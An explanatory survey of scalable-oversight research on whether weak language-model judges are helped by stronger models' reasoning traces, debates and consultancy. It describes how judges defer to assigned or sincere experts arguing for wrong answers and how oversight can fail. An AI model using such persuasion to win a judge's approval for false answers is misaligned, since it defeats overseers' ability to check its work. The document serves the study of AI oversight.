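# Does reading expert reasoning help weaker language models answer questions they cannot solve alone?

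## What does it mean for expert reasoning to help a weaker model?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a supervisor can give accurate feedback to a system that knows more or reasons better than they do. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate a language model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that rate well. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gives the example of asking an AI for a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Someone who doesn't understand the science can hardly give feedback that makes the report more correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks. The problem continues after training, because the overseer of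 a system in use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

One proposed remedy is to have a stronger model write out its working, argue for its conclusion or attack another model's answer, and let the supervisor read this before deciding. In many experiments, the supervisor is a weaker language model, which is cheap to use, and the questions have known answers. Researchers can then measure how much more often the weaker model is right after reading the expert's reasoning than without it.

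One example question is whether 2,047 is a prime number, with the options "prime" and "not prime". (It is not prime, because 23 × 89 = 2,047.) The *judge* is the weaker model, or the person, who has to pick an option. The *experts* are the stronger or better-informed models whose reasoning the judge reads. The *unaided baseline* is the judge's accuracy on such questions without expert reasoning. Papers also call it direct QA or the naive judge.

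In a *debate*, one expert argues for "prime" and another for "not prime", and the judge reads both. In a *consultancy*, the judge hears from only one expert, the consultant. Under *assigned consultancy*, the experimenter tells the consultant which option to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A consultant assigned "prime" can build a respectable case using only true statements: 2,047 is 2¹¹ − 1, the numbers 2² − 1, 2³ − 1, 2⁵ − 1 and 2⁷ − 1 are all prime, and no prime up to 19 divides 2,047. Under *open consultancy*, the consultant works the problem out and argues for whatever it concludes. In the *proposer and critic* format, one expert offers an answer and the other says whether it agrees, and why.

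### Why debate might work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to win debates before a human judge. Their case rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, an opponent can refute the expert defending "prime" by multiplying 23 and 89. The judge might never have found these factors, but can check the multiplication. An expert that expects this reply has reason not to defend "prime". Irving and colleagues therefore hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the original game, the debaters choose what to argue for and may even agree, but most later experiments assign them opposite answers.

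The argument also applies to questions without a one-line proof. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims to know the number of primes below 2³⁰ (a little over a billion). The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, names a wrong half, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After thirty splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests it. The judge can reject a false total with some arithmetic and one primality test, as long as Bob can find a wrong half at each step.

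Complexity theory has a more general version of this idea. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can solve only problems in the class P alone, but can check supplied solutions to problems in the class NP. Irving and colleagues prove that the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by judging a debate of polynomial length, if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists think it is much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this result only as an analogy, and say that whether their central claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

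Debate needs an opponent who finds the flaw and a judge who can follow the refutation. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the worry that on questions such as which immigration policy is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win, and that some false arguments may be too complex to refute in the space of a debate. The theory also concerns debaters whose training has converged, whereas most experimenters so far, including Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, have prompted existing models to debate without training them for it.

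### Knowing more and reasoning better

In 2018 language models were too poor at dialogue to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Their debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and the judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of it. With six random pixels the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures. (The two figures are not quite like for like: the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the debate judge between two, although the liar could pick whichever wrong digit worked best.)

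In an *information gap*, the experts can read or see something that the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created one in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by asking questions about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read and quote from. In 91% of their debates, the judge started out nearly undecided, with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later created the same kind of gap, also with science-fiction stories, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

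With a *reasoning gap*, the judge and experts see the same material, but the experts are better at solving the problem, as in the 2,047 example. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap. They hid an article from the judge in some tasks, and in others set mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tested a mixed case by giving a calculator to the expert but not the judge.

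The same rise in accuracy means different things across the two gaps. When the story is hidden, a quoted sentence gives the judge a fact it could not have worked out by reasoning. Because the unaided judge was close to guessing, an honest and relevant quotation can raise its accuracy a lot. When nothing is hidden, the judge can already see the whole problem, so the expert's text can only save it work or correct a mistake. A rise in accuracy with hidden stories is therefore weak evidence that a judge can follow reasoning it could not have produced.

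### Answering a question and checking an answer

Some experiments ask the judge to answer the question. Others show it a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is right, which is what a supervisor has to decide when giving rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles where the solver must infer a rule and produce an exact grid. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone. The proper unaided baseline for checking is the judge's verdict when it sees only the problem and the proposed answer, not its 12.5% solving rate, because a coin toss would correctly label about half of another model's answers as right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues include that baseline, then add first a defence by the proposer and then an objection by a critic.

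Checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one. In one set of experiments, stronger models that solved 60–74% of problems labelled 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. Accepting every answer would have scored only about as well as the solve rate, so having just two labels to choose from does not alone explain the difference. How much easier checking is depends on what comes with the answer. A judge told only that 2047 is not prime has nearly as much work to do as before, but can check the claim quickly if also given the factors 23 × 89.

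### What "cannot solve" can mean

In the loosest sense, a model cannot solve a set of questions alone if its average accuracy on them is low. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones. Working by itself, the smallest of the weaker models, Qwen3-0.6B, had solved 8% of a set of logic puzzles, 16% of competition mathematics problems and 41% of a multiple-choice knowledge test. It effectively cannot do the logic puzzles, but it can do a good part of the knowledge test. An average also doesn't show whether gains from reading the reasoning came on questions the model cannot solve alone or on ones it already gets right about half the time.

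We can define help more finely by checking, for each question, whether the judge's first answer was wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges commit to an answer, read, and answer again. They argue that without the first answer, accuracy after a debate could reflect either the debate or what the judge already knew. However, one wrong answer may be a slip that the judge would have corrected on a second try anyway.

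In the strictest sense, a model cannot solve a problem alone if it fails on every one of many attempts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) deals with problems on which every answer sampled from a model is wrong. An automatic checker that gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong then scores every attempt 0, so a training method that learns from differences between attempts' scores learns nothing. This sense suits open-ended problems but hardly applies to two-option questions, where eight random guesses are all wrong only 1 time in 256.

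### Corrected answers and lost answers

Suppose a judge answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right. It then reads the experts' reasoning and answers again. It corrects 20 of its 40 errors but changes 6 of its right answers to wrong ones, so it finishes with 60 + 20 − 6 = 74 right.

The judge corrected half the errors, about as many as it would have corrected by tossing a coin on those 40 questions.

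| Judge's first answer | Questions | Right after reading | Right after a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 | about 30 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | about 20 |
| All | 100 | 74 | about 50 |

A study that collects only the questions a judge got wrong, and reports that the judge got half of them right after reading, hasn't shown that reading helped, because a coin flip could do the same. The difference between reading and guessing is in the top row, where the coin flip changes 30 right answers to wrong ones and reading changes only 6.

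A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and some errors disappear on a second try with no help. A retry control accounts for this by having the same judge answer the same questions again without the expert's text. Only improvement beyond that counts as help. If the judge's aided answer is a majority vote over several attempts, the control should use one too. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that debate on reasoning tasks did no better than majority voting over the same number of model responses. Debate also needs a control for the amount of expert text, because two experts produce more than one. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems by giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one, which did not close the gap to debate.

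### Scoring a judge that accepts everything

Accuracy can make a judge that checks nothing look better than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give an example in a reply to a reader of their post, *When does debate help a weak judge*. If 60.8% of the proposed answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 0.608 but catches no errors.

Macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts every answer. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for the classes "correct" and "incorrect", where F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 0.608, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 1, so F1 is 0.756. For "incorrect", F1 is 0 because the judge rejects no answers. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.378.

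Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, even when they are guessing. If half the proposed answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. After a reader raised this objection, *When does debate help a weak judge* recomputed its results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, and is zero for any random judge. The reported gains from debate remained.

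### Help compared with what?

Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one persuasive expert is wrong half the time and the judge cannot tell when. It makes sense as a model of that danger, but it is a lenient baseline for measuring help, because a judge that believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, whatever it could have done alone. For example, if a judge gets 60% right unaided, 52% in consultancy and 59% in debate, debate beats consultancy by seven points even though the judge does slightly better unaided than in debate.

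Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed assigned consultancy on every type of task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over a judge working alone, and they say consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that the comparison shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

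In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to argue for, so it is never forced to defend a falsehood, but a judge can then score well just by believing it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert picks its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a weak judge could reach 90% accuracy through *deference*, adopting the expert's conclusion without examining it. Deference helps someone who only wants right answers from an expert known to be reliable, but it offers no protection when the expert is wrong, which is when oversight is needed. Sudhir and colleagues' measure instead compares how strongly the judge believes an expert arguing for the truth with how strongly it believes one arguing for a falsehood. If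 the judge gives those experts' answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, and a judge that believes both equally scores zero.

Even the unaided baseline is easy to beat when there is an information gap, because a judge working alone has less information than one reading a debate. Khan and colleagues therefore also measured a ceiling by giving the judge model the full story and letting it answer directly.

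## Does a correct worked solution help a weaker model?

The simplest kind of expert help is a worked solution that is usually correct and wasn't written to persuade anyone. Many current models already write out long step-by-step solutions before answering. Researchers call this text a *reasoning trace*, and another model can read it. In a trace for 2,047, a model might write that a composite number of this size must have a prime factor below 46, then try 3, 5, 7 and so on until it finds that 23 divides 2,047 exactly.

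A weaker model could copy the conclusion from the end of this trace, or it could take over partway and do the remaining divisions itself. Its accuracy rises by the same amount either way, so researchers cut traces off before the answer appears and check whether the weaker model still gets it right.

### What a complete trace does for accuracy

Cheng and colleagues passed traces from three open models to four weaker ones. The experts were Qwen3-4B, a later "thinking" version of it, and GPT-OSS-20B. The judges were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. All of these experts and judges are small by current standards. The Llama judge has more parameters than two of the experts, so "stronger" here means only that the experts score higher on the tests.

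The models took three tests. AIME is an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro is a knowledge test with ten options per question. In ZebraLogic, the solver uses clues to fill in a grid of houses and facts about their residents, and must get the whole grid right. The table shows scores averaged over the models in each role.

| Test | Judges alone | Experts | Gap left after a complete trace |
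|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 34% | 77% | 0.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 57% | 80% | 0.5 points |
| ZebraLogic | 26% | 89% | 3.6 points |

Complete traces more than doubled the judges' accuracy on AIME and more than tripled it on ZebraLogic. Part of the remaining gap on ZebraLogic came from answers in the wrong format.

The judges scored almost exactly the same as the experts, which is also what pure copying would produce. The experts got between 16% and 30% of the AIME problems wrong, so a judge that caught some of their errors and otherwise followed them would have beaten them.

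### Copying the answer or continuing the reasoning

To see what the judges were doing, Cheng and colleagues split each trace into ten pieces of similar length. A judge saw the first piece, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. They used two modes, one in which the judge had to answer at once and one in which it could continue reasoning from where the text stopped. The judge made five attempts at each length, and the majority answer counted.

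*Answer leakage* means the text shown already contains the correct final answer. Suppose the trace for 2,047 stops after 19, before it reaches an answer. A judge that must answer at once has seen seven failed divisions and may well conclude that the number is prime, while a judge that can continue only has to try 23 to find a factor.

On AIME, the two modes gave nearly opposite results. When the judges had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point of leakage. The accuracy of the four judges also rose almost in step as the trace grew, even though their scores alone ranged from 16% to 46%. This looks like copying, since a judge's own skill made hardly any difference. When the judges could continue, 88.1% of their first correct answers came *before* leakage. (Both figures leave out problems that the expert got wrong or that the judge never got right.)

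The 88.1% overstates the help, because it can include problems that the judge could solve anyway. Qwen3-1.7B solves nearly half of the AIME problems alone, and it may answer those correctly from the first piece onwards, whatever that piece contains. Cheng and colleagues also counted only the cases where the judge failed without any trace and then succeeded before the answer had appeared, and found 494. Three years of AIME have 90 problems, so the 12 pairings of expert and judge give 1,080 cases. Based on their scores, the judges failed alone in roughly 700 of these. By this estimate, a partial trace without the answer helped the judge succeed in most of the cases it had failed alone.

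The useful text gave an approach in about half of the 494 cases and actual progress in about half. In an example of the first kind, an AIME problem concerns a game in which players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens. The partial trace defined a losing position and gave the rule for finding losing positions, but did not apply it. In an example of the second kind, a problem asks for the number of triples of non-negative whole numbers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. The partial trace had already reduced the second equation to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. A language model sorted the cases, and its labels matched the researchers' on 42 of the 50 they checked, so the even split is approximate.

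Some of the 494 are probably luck. Each longer piece of trace gave the judge a fresh set of attempts, and one success was enough to count. The majority vote limits the effect of luck, but only a retry control would show how much remains.

On the other two tests, leakage explains less. When the judges had to answer MMLU-Pro questions immediately, 64.4% of their first correct answers came before leakage. Many of these answers seem to come from the judges' own knowledge, because some judges were well ahead of others before seeing any of the trace. In ZebraLogic, the answer is a grid, which can leak one cell at a time. Judges that had to answer immediately first got the grid right when, on average, 82.8% of its cells had appeared in the trace. Judges that could continue needed only 37.7%, so they worked out most of the grid themselves. However, Qwen3-1.7B could solve 62% of these puzzles unaided.

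*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with a larger size gap between expert and judge. Qwen3-0.6B was given partial traces from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME problems. With as little as 20% of a trace, it began to solve problems it could not solve before. Traces from both models helped, but those from Qwen3-32B, which is in the same family as the small model, helped more.

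Their explanation is that a few steps account for much of a problem's difficulty. They define the *potential* of a partial trace as the probability that a model continuing from it reaches the right answer, and estimate it by sampling 128 continuations. In models' own correct AIME solutions, they often found a short stretch where the potential rose sharply. An old AIME problem shows why this might happen. The task is to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1, which is tedious to work out by hand. But n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 always equals (n² + 3n + 1)², so with n = 28 the square root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. A solver who is given this identity has only a little arithmetic left.

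A model can struggle with steps that a person wouldn't expect to be hard. On a problem about walking speeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably set up the two equations and solved for the first unknown, but tended to fail when substituting that value to find the second. An expert that writes only the steps a human teacher would consider important could leave out the one a weak model needs.

### Problems the judge almost never solves

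Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, used a stricter criterion for questions a model cannot solve alone. They had each model attempt 1,507 mathematics questions eight times and, for each of ten models, kept the questions it solved at most once. They then placed the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace at the start of the weaker model's own reasoning and let the weaker model continue.

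The results were much less encouraging on these questions, which the ten models answered correctly 26.7% of the time on average, with a range of 19.7% to 35.0%. None exceeded 9.2% on the questions that were too hard for all ten. Pairing a model with the expert whose traces it had trained on did not help.

Leakage accounts for much of even this. On average, 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the answer. Even if the models had copied it every time, copying would explain only 18.6 of the 26.7 points, leaving 8.1 for everything else. The models often rejected a correct answer in the trace and went wrong, so the part not due to copying must be larger than 8.1 points. It is unclear how much larger, and some of it would have come from simply retrying, since the selection allowed questions that a model had solved once in eight attempts. Scores on programming questions were higher, up to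 47.3% on the questions that all the tested models found too hard, but most of the partial traces for programming questions contained the answer.

Li and Goyal tested Qwen3-1.7B and the Llama model, as did Cheng and colleagues, so a difference in judges can't fully explain such different results. Experimental design explains some of the gap. Li and Goyal never showed more than 80% of a trace, and the answer tends to appear late. They also averaged over all trace lengths, whereas one success at any length was enough for inclusion in the count of 494. The questions that all ten models fail are also unusual, because even a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model can't answer them and any question with a faulty answer key is likely to be among them.

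The remainder is probably a real effect of difficulty. Finishing someone else's solution still takes some ability, and the experiments are consistent with a partial trace helping most on problems only slightly beyond the judge's ability. Neither experiment directly varied how far the problems exceeded that ability. This pattern would be bad for oversight, because a supervisor most needs help on the problems furthest beyond its ability.

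### Whose traces are most useful?

The best experts don't necessarily write the most helpful solutions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic questions from the American law school admission test. The readers were two small models with no special training in reasoning, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

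Their measure is *transfer utility*. They cut a trace after every third sentence, let the weak model continue from each cut, and record whether it gets the right answer. Plotting its accuracy against the percentage of the trace shown gives a curve, and transfer utility is the average height of that curve:

TU = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x), summed over the points x in X

Here X is the set of points 2%, 4%, …, 100%, and μ(x) is the weak models' average accuracy after seeing x% of a trace. If the models were right 30% of the time throughout the first half of a trace and 70% throughout the second, transfer utility would be 0.5. A trace that is useless until it gives the answer in its last line scores low, even though a judge that reads all of it will be right. The main measure uses only traces that end in the correct answer.

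On mathematics, transfer utility ranged from 0.34 to 0.60. The weak models solve about 21% of such problems alone, so even the least useful traces seem to have helped. However, problems that an expert has solved are likely to be easier than average, so this comparison may overstate the benefit.

The most accurate expert, GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the least helpful. It scored 81% over the three tests but ranked eleventh out of twelve in transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B was second in transfer utility, although its accuracy of 58% ranked eighth. Across all models and tests, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, so more accurate models had a weak tendency to write less useful traces.

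Differences in trace length explain little of the negative correlation between accuracy and usefulness. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, the correlation barely changed, to −0.37. Longer traces were more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked first in transfer utility, wrote an average of 2,164 tokens (word pieces) per mathematics problem, compared with 581 for GPT-OSS-120B.

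A trace could also score well through leakage, by giving its answer early without teaching the reader anything. Early answers were fairly uncommon. In mathematics, 15.6% of correct traces contained the answer before the halfway point, and in traces that contained it at all, it typically first appeared about 87% of the way through. Roytburg and colleagues recalculated transfer utility without any text in which the answer had already appeared, and the new ranking agreed well with the old one (a correlation of 0.81). The main exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from first to sixth place on mathematics and from second to ninth on science, so much of its apparent helpfulness in those subjects came from giving the answer early.

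The paper is also unclear about which problems each expert's score covers. It describes them both as the problems that expert solved and as the problems all the experts solved. If the first description is correct, weaker experts are scored on easier problems on average, and this alone could make the correlation negative.

Even if the correlation holds, it doesn't justify choosing a worse expert. On the science questions, OpenReasoning-32B had the highest transfer utility (0.67, against 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B), but it solved only 29% of them, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 70%. Someone who wants correct answers would probably do better with complete traces from GPT-OSS-120B.

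A comparison of much newer models also suggests that weaker models can have trouble using a terse solution. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models one another's reasoning on competition mathematics and had them answer without further reasoning. Stronger readers nearly matched the expert's accuracy, even with the most compressed traces. Weaker readers fell further short, though they still did much better than they did unaided. They sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the text contained the right one. The shortfall did not always grow as readers got weaker, and the experts' traces differed in more than compression, so compression is only a likely cause.

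### Telling good steps from bad

So far the expert has usually been right, but a judge that follows a good solution may follow a bad one just as readily. Cheng and colleagues warn that passing traces between models can spread the stronger model's mistakes. Using several judges offers limited protection. On AIME problems, stopping at the first point where all four of their judges agreed gave an accuracy 11.9 points below the expert's. Waiting until the judges agreed at two successive lengths removed the loss, but 91.7% of these lasting agreements came after leakage, when the judges had just read the answer, so their agreement doesn't show that it was right.

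When Roytburg and colleagues repeated their measurement on traces that ended in a wrong answer, transfer utility fell by 33 points on average. Misleading steps in those traces are one likely reason. Another is that the problems experts get wrong tend to be harder, so a weak model would do worse on them anyway.

They also tested more directly whether weak models can spot errors. The judge saw a problem and a complete trace and had to say whether the reasoning was correct. Some wrong traces were natural failures on problems that most of the experts got wrong. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one subtle mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on wrong traces and its accuracy on correct ones. Guessing scores 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for inserted errors and the second for natural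 ones.

| Judge | Mathematics | Law school logic | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.54 / 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

Phi-3-Mini solves only 21% of the mathematics problems, but it can usually tell whether someone else's solution is correct. Errors such as a wrong sign or a bad multiplication are visible on the page. All three judges were close to guessing on graduate science. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that errors there are often factual, and a reader who doesn't know the facts can't detect them from the reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B was no better than chance on mathematics either, so a judge can be too weak to detect even visible errors.

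The 21% is a solving rate, though, which is too low a baseline for yes-or-no verdicts. The natural errors also come from harder problems, so a judge might reject a solution because the problem looks hard, without finding the mistake. The inserted errors avoid this. On the law school questions, where the two types can be compared, Phi-3-Mini scored much lower with inserted errors (0.65) than with natural ones (0.83).

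Li and Goyal tested a cruder kind of bad step. They took mathematics questions that all 15 of their models answered correctly eight times out of eight, interrupted each model's reasoning with a passage of its own reasoning about a *different* question, and let it continue. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%. Being better at mathematics did not protect a model, since AM-Thinking-32B, the best solver of the 15, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

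The way the text reached the model may explain part of this. Li and Goyal placed it inside the model's own reasoning, so nothing marked it as coming from elsewhere. When they kept the opening paragraph of the model's original reasoning, which usually restates the question, all but two of the models recovered more than 83.5% of the time. A judge that reads an expert's text as someone else's work might be more careful with it. The judge may also need to be more careful, because an argument that an expert builds to convince it of a wrong answer is very different from a passage about another question or a single arithmetic slip.

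## What happens when the weaker model reads one argument that may be wrong?

A judge that cannot check an argument still has to decide how far to trust the expert. A small model shows what that trust is worth. Suppose the judge is right with probability *a* when it works alone. After reading, it adopts the expert's answer with probability *d* and otherwise keeps its own. The expert is right with probability *c*. The judge's final accuracy is then

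dc + (1 − d)a

This is the same as a + d(c − a), so reading helps only if c is greater than a. More deference makes the gain or the loss larger.

Suppose a judge never evaluates the expert's argument. It defers to the expert 40% of the time and otherwise answers on its own, with 70% accuracy. Under assigned consultancy, the expert is right half the time, so the judge's overall accuracy drops to 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62. With an expert that is right 90% of the time, the same judge reaches 0.78.

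### What discernment would add

The formula assumes that the judge defers just as often to a wrong expert as to a right one. A judge with some discernment would defer more often to the right one. If it defers with probability d₁ when the expert is right and d₂ when the expert is wrong, and its own accuracy is the same in both cases, reading changes its accuracy by

c × d₁ × (1 − a) − (1 − c) × d₂ × a

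The first term counts the judge's errors that the expert corrects when it is right, and the second counts the judge's right answers that the expert turns wrong when it is mistaken. The table applies this to the judge that scores 70% alone.

| Defers to a right expert | Defers to a wrong expert | Accuracy if the expert is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the expert is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
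| 40% | 40% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 30% | 67% | 81% |
| 60% | 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 20% | 60% | 52% | 71% |

Under assigned consultancy, this judge has more right answers to lose than errors to correct. It gains only if it defers to right experts at least 2.3 times as often as to wrong ones. The judge in the second row therefore does worse than it did alone, even though it has some discernment. The judge in the last row defers to wrong experts three times as often as to right ones, yet it gains slightly from reading an expert that is usually right. We therefore can't infer much about a judge's discernment from its accuracy unless we also know how often the expert was right.

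### Consultants that were assigned a side and consultants that chose one

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of consultancy in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and four judges that were weaker or equally strong. The consultant argued for three rounds, in turns of about 150 words, and the judge could ask it questions. For assigned consultancy, they ran every question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, which fixes c at 0.50.

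On questions about images, where the judge could see everything, judges were significantly less accurate after assigned consultancy than when answering alone. The same probably happened to two of the four judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on text questions with nothing hidden, because both did better alone than after a debate, and debate beat consultancy. The model predicts such losses for judges with little discernment. Questioning the consultant doesn't seem to have improved their discernment much, because cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

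For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. Judges were "equally convinced" whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong.

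If a judge agrees with the consultant equally often whether the consultant is right or wrong, its agreement carries no information about which is the case. Suppose a judge agrees 80% of the time either way. On the text questions with nothing hidden, where the consultant is right 84% of the time, the judge would score 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20, or about 70%. Accepting every answer from the consultant would score 84%. The judge lowers accuracy because it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, and most of the answers are right.

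Equal agreement is also a worse result than the simple model predicts. The judge with a = 0.70 and d = 0.40 sides with a right expert 82% of the time but with a wrong expert only 58% of the time, because it would often have picked the right answer on its own. Kenton and colleagues' judges seem to have lacked this protection, most likely because their errors overlapped with the consultant's. Questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong tend to be hard, and a weaker judge will often get them wrong too.

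A comparison between the two kinds of consultancy supports this. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant argued for the right answer, but when it argued for a wrong one, they did worse if the consultant would have chosen that answer itself. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to those questions being harder. Another possibility is that a model argues less well for an answer it can tell is false. Developers had trained these models partly to be honest, which Kenton and colleagues warn may have hampered the dishonest consultants. Under either explanation, many wrong arguments in assigned consultancy are easier to see through than those an expert would make sincerely.

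The result matters most for training. If developers reward an expert whenever the judge agrees with it, and the judge agrees as readily when the expert is wrong as when it is right, training will reinforce the expert's errors too.

### Does defending an answer help the judge assess it?

To separate the effect of an expert's argument from that of its answer, Elasky and colleagues compared judges that saw only the proposed solution with judges that also read two rounds of speeches defending it. Both groups saw the same solution, so any difference between them comes from the speeches.

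The table gives the macro-F1 scores from *When does debate help a weak judge*, where 0.5 is roughly what a coin toss would score.

| Task | Expert / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | −0.106 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | −0.084 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | −0.068 |
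| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | −0.012 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | +0.012 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | +0.031 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | −0.006 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | +0.047 |

The defence made all three judges worse at mathematics and left two of them not far above chance. It made little difference on programming and the puzzles. The largest gain was five points, for Gemini 3 Flash, but it was measured on only 120 puzzles and could easily be luck.

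The mathematics result is consistent with the finding that worked solutions help. In pilot runs on mathematics, the expert was prompted to show its work step by step, so the "solution only" judges probably already had a derivation to read, and the defence added only advocacy.

Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that judges wrongly agreed with the expert much more often when they saw a defence. A made-up example shows how this can lower macro-F1 so much. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that sees only the solutions accepts 65 right ones and 13 wrong ones. After reading the defences, it accepts 73 right ones and 21 wrong ones.

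| | Solution only | Solution and defence |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 75) | 65 | 73 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 25) | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The judge now accepts eight more right solutions and eight more wrong ones, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it catches 4 errors instead of 12. It accepts more of both because it defers more to the expert, which always argues that its solution is right.

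A push towards agreement can be useful if the judge rejects too many correct answers on its own. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that the expert's explanations helped judges accept more correct solutions, but also led them to accept more wrong ones. Whether a defence helps overall therefore depends partly on whether the judge was mostly rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones without it.

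On programming and the puzzles, judges seemed to keep checking answers that came with a defence, which is evidence against the idea that they accept such answers because they stop checking. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the solution itself. In all five pairings of expert and judge on these tasks, the share of verdicts with such signs was somewhat higher with a defence than without one. For gpt-oss-20B, it was 82% against 67%. These figures cover only correct verdicts, though, so judges might still skip the checking when they are wrong. The figures also leave out mathematics, where the defence did the most harm.

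### Telling the judge to be suspicious

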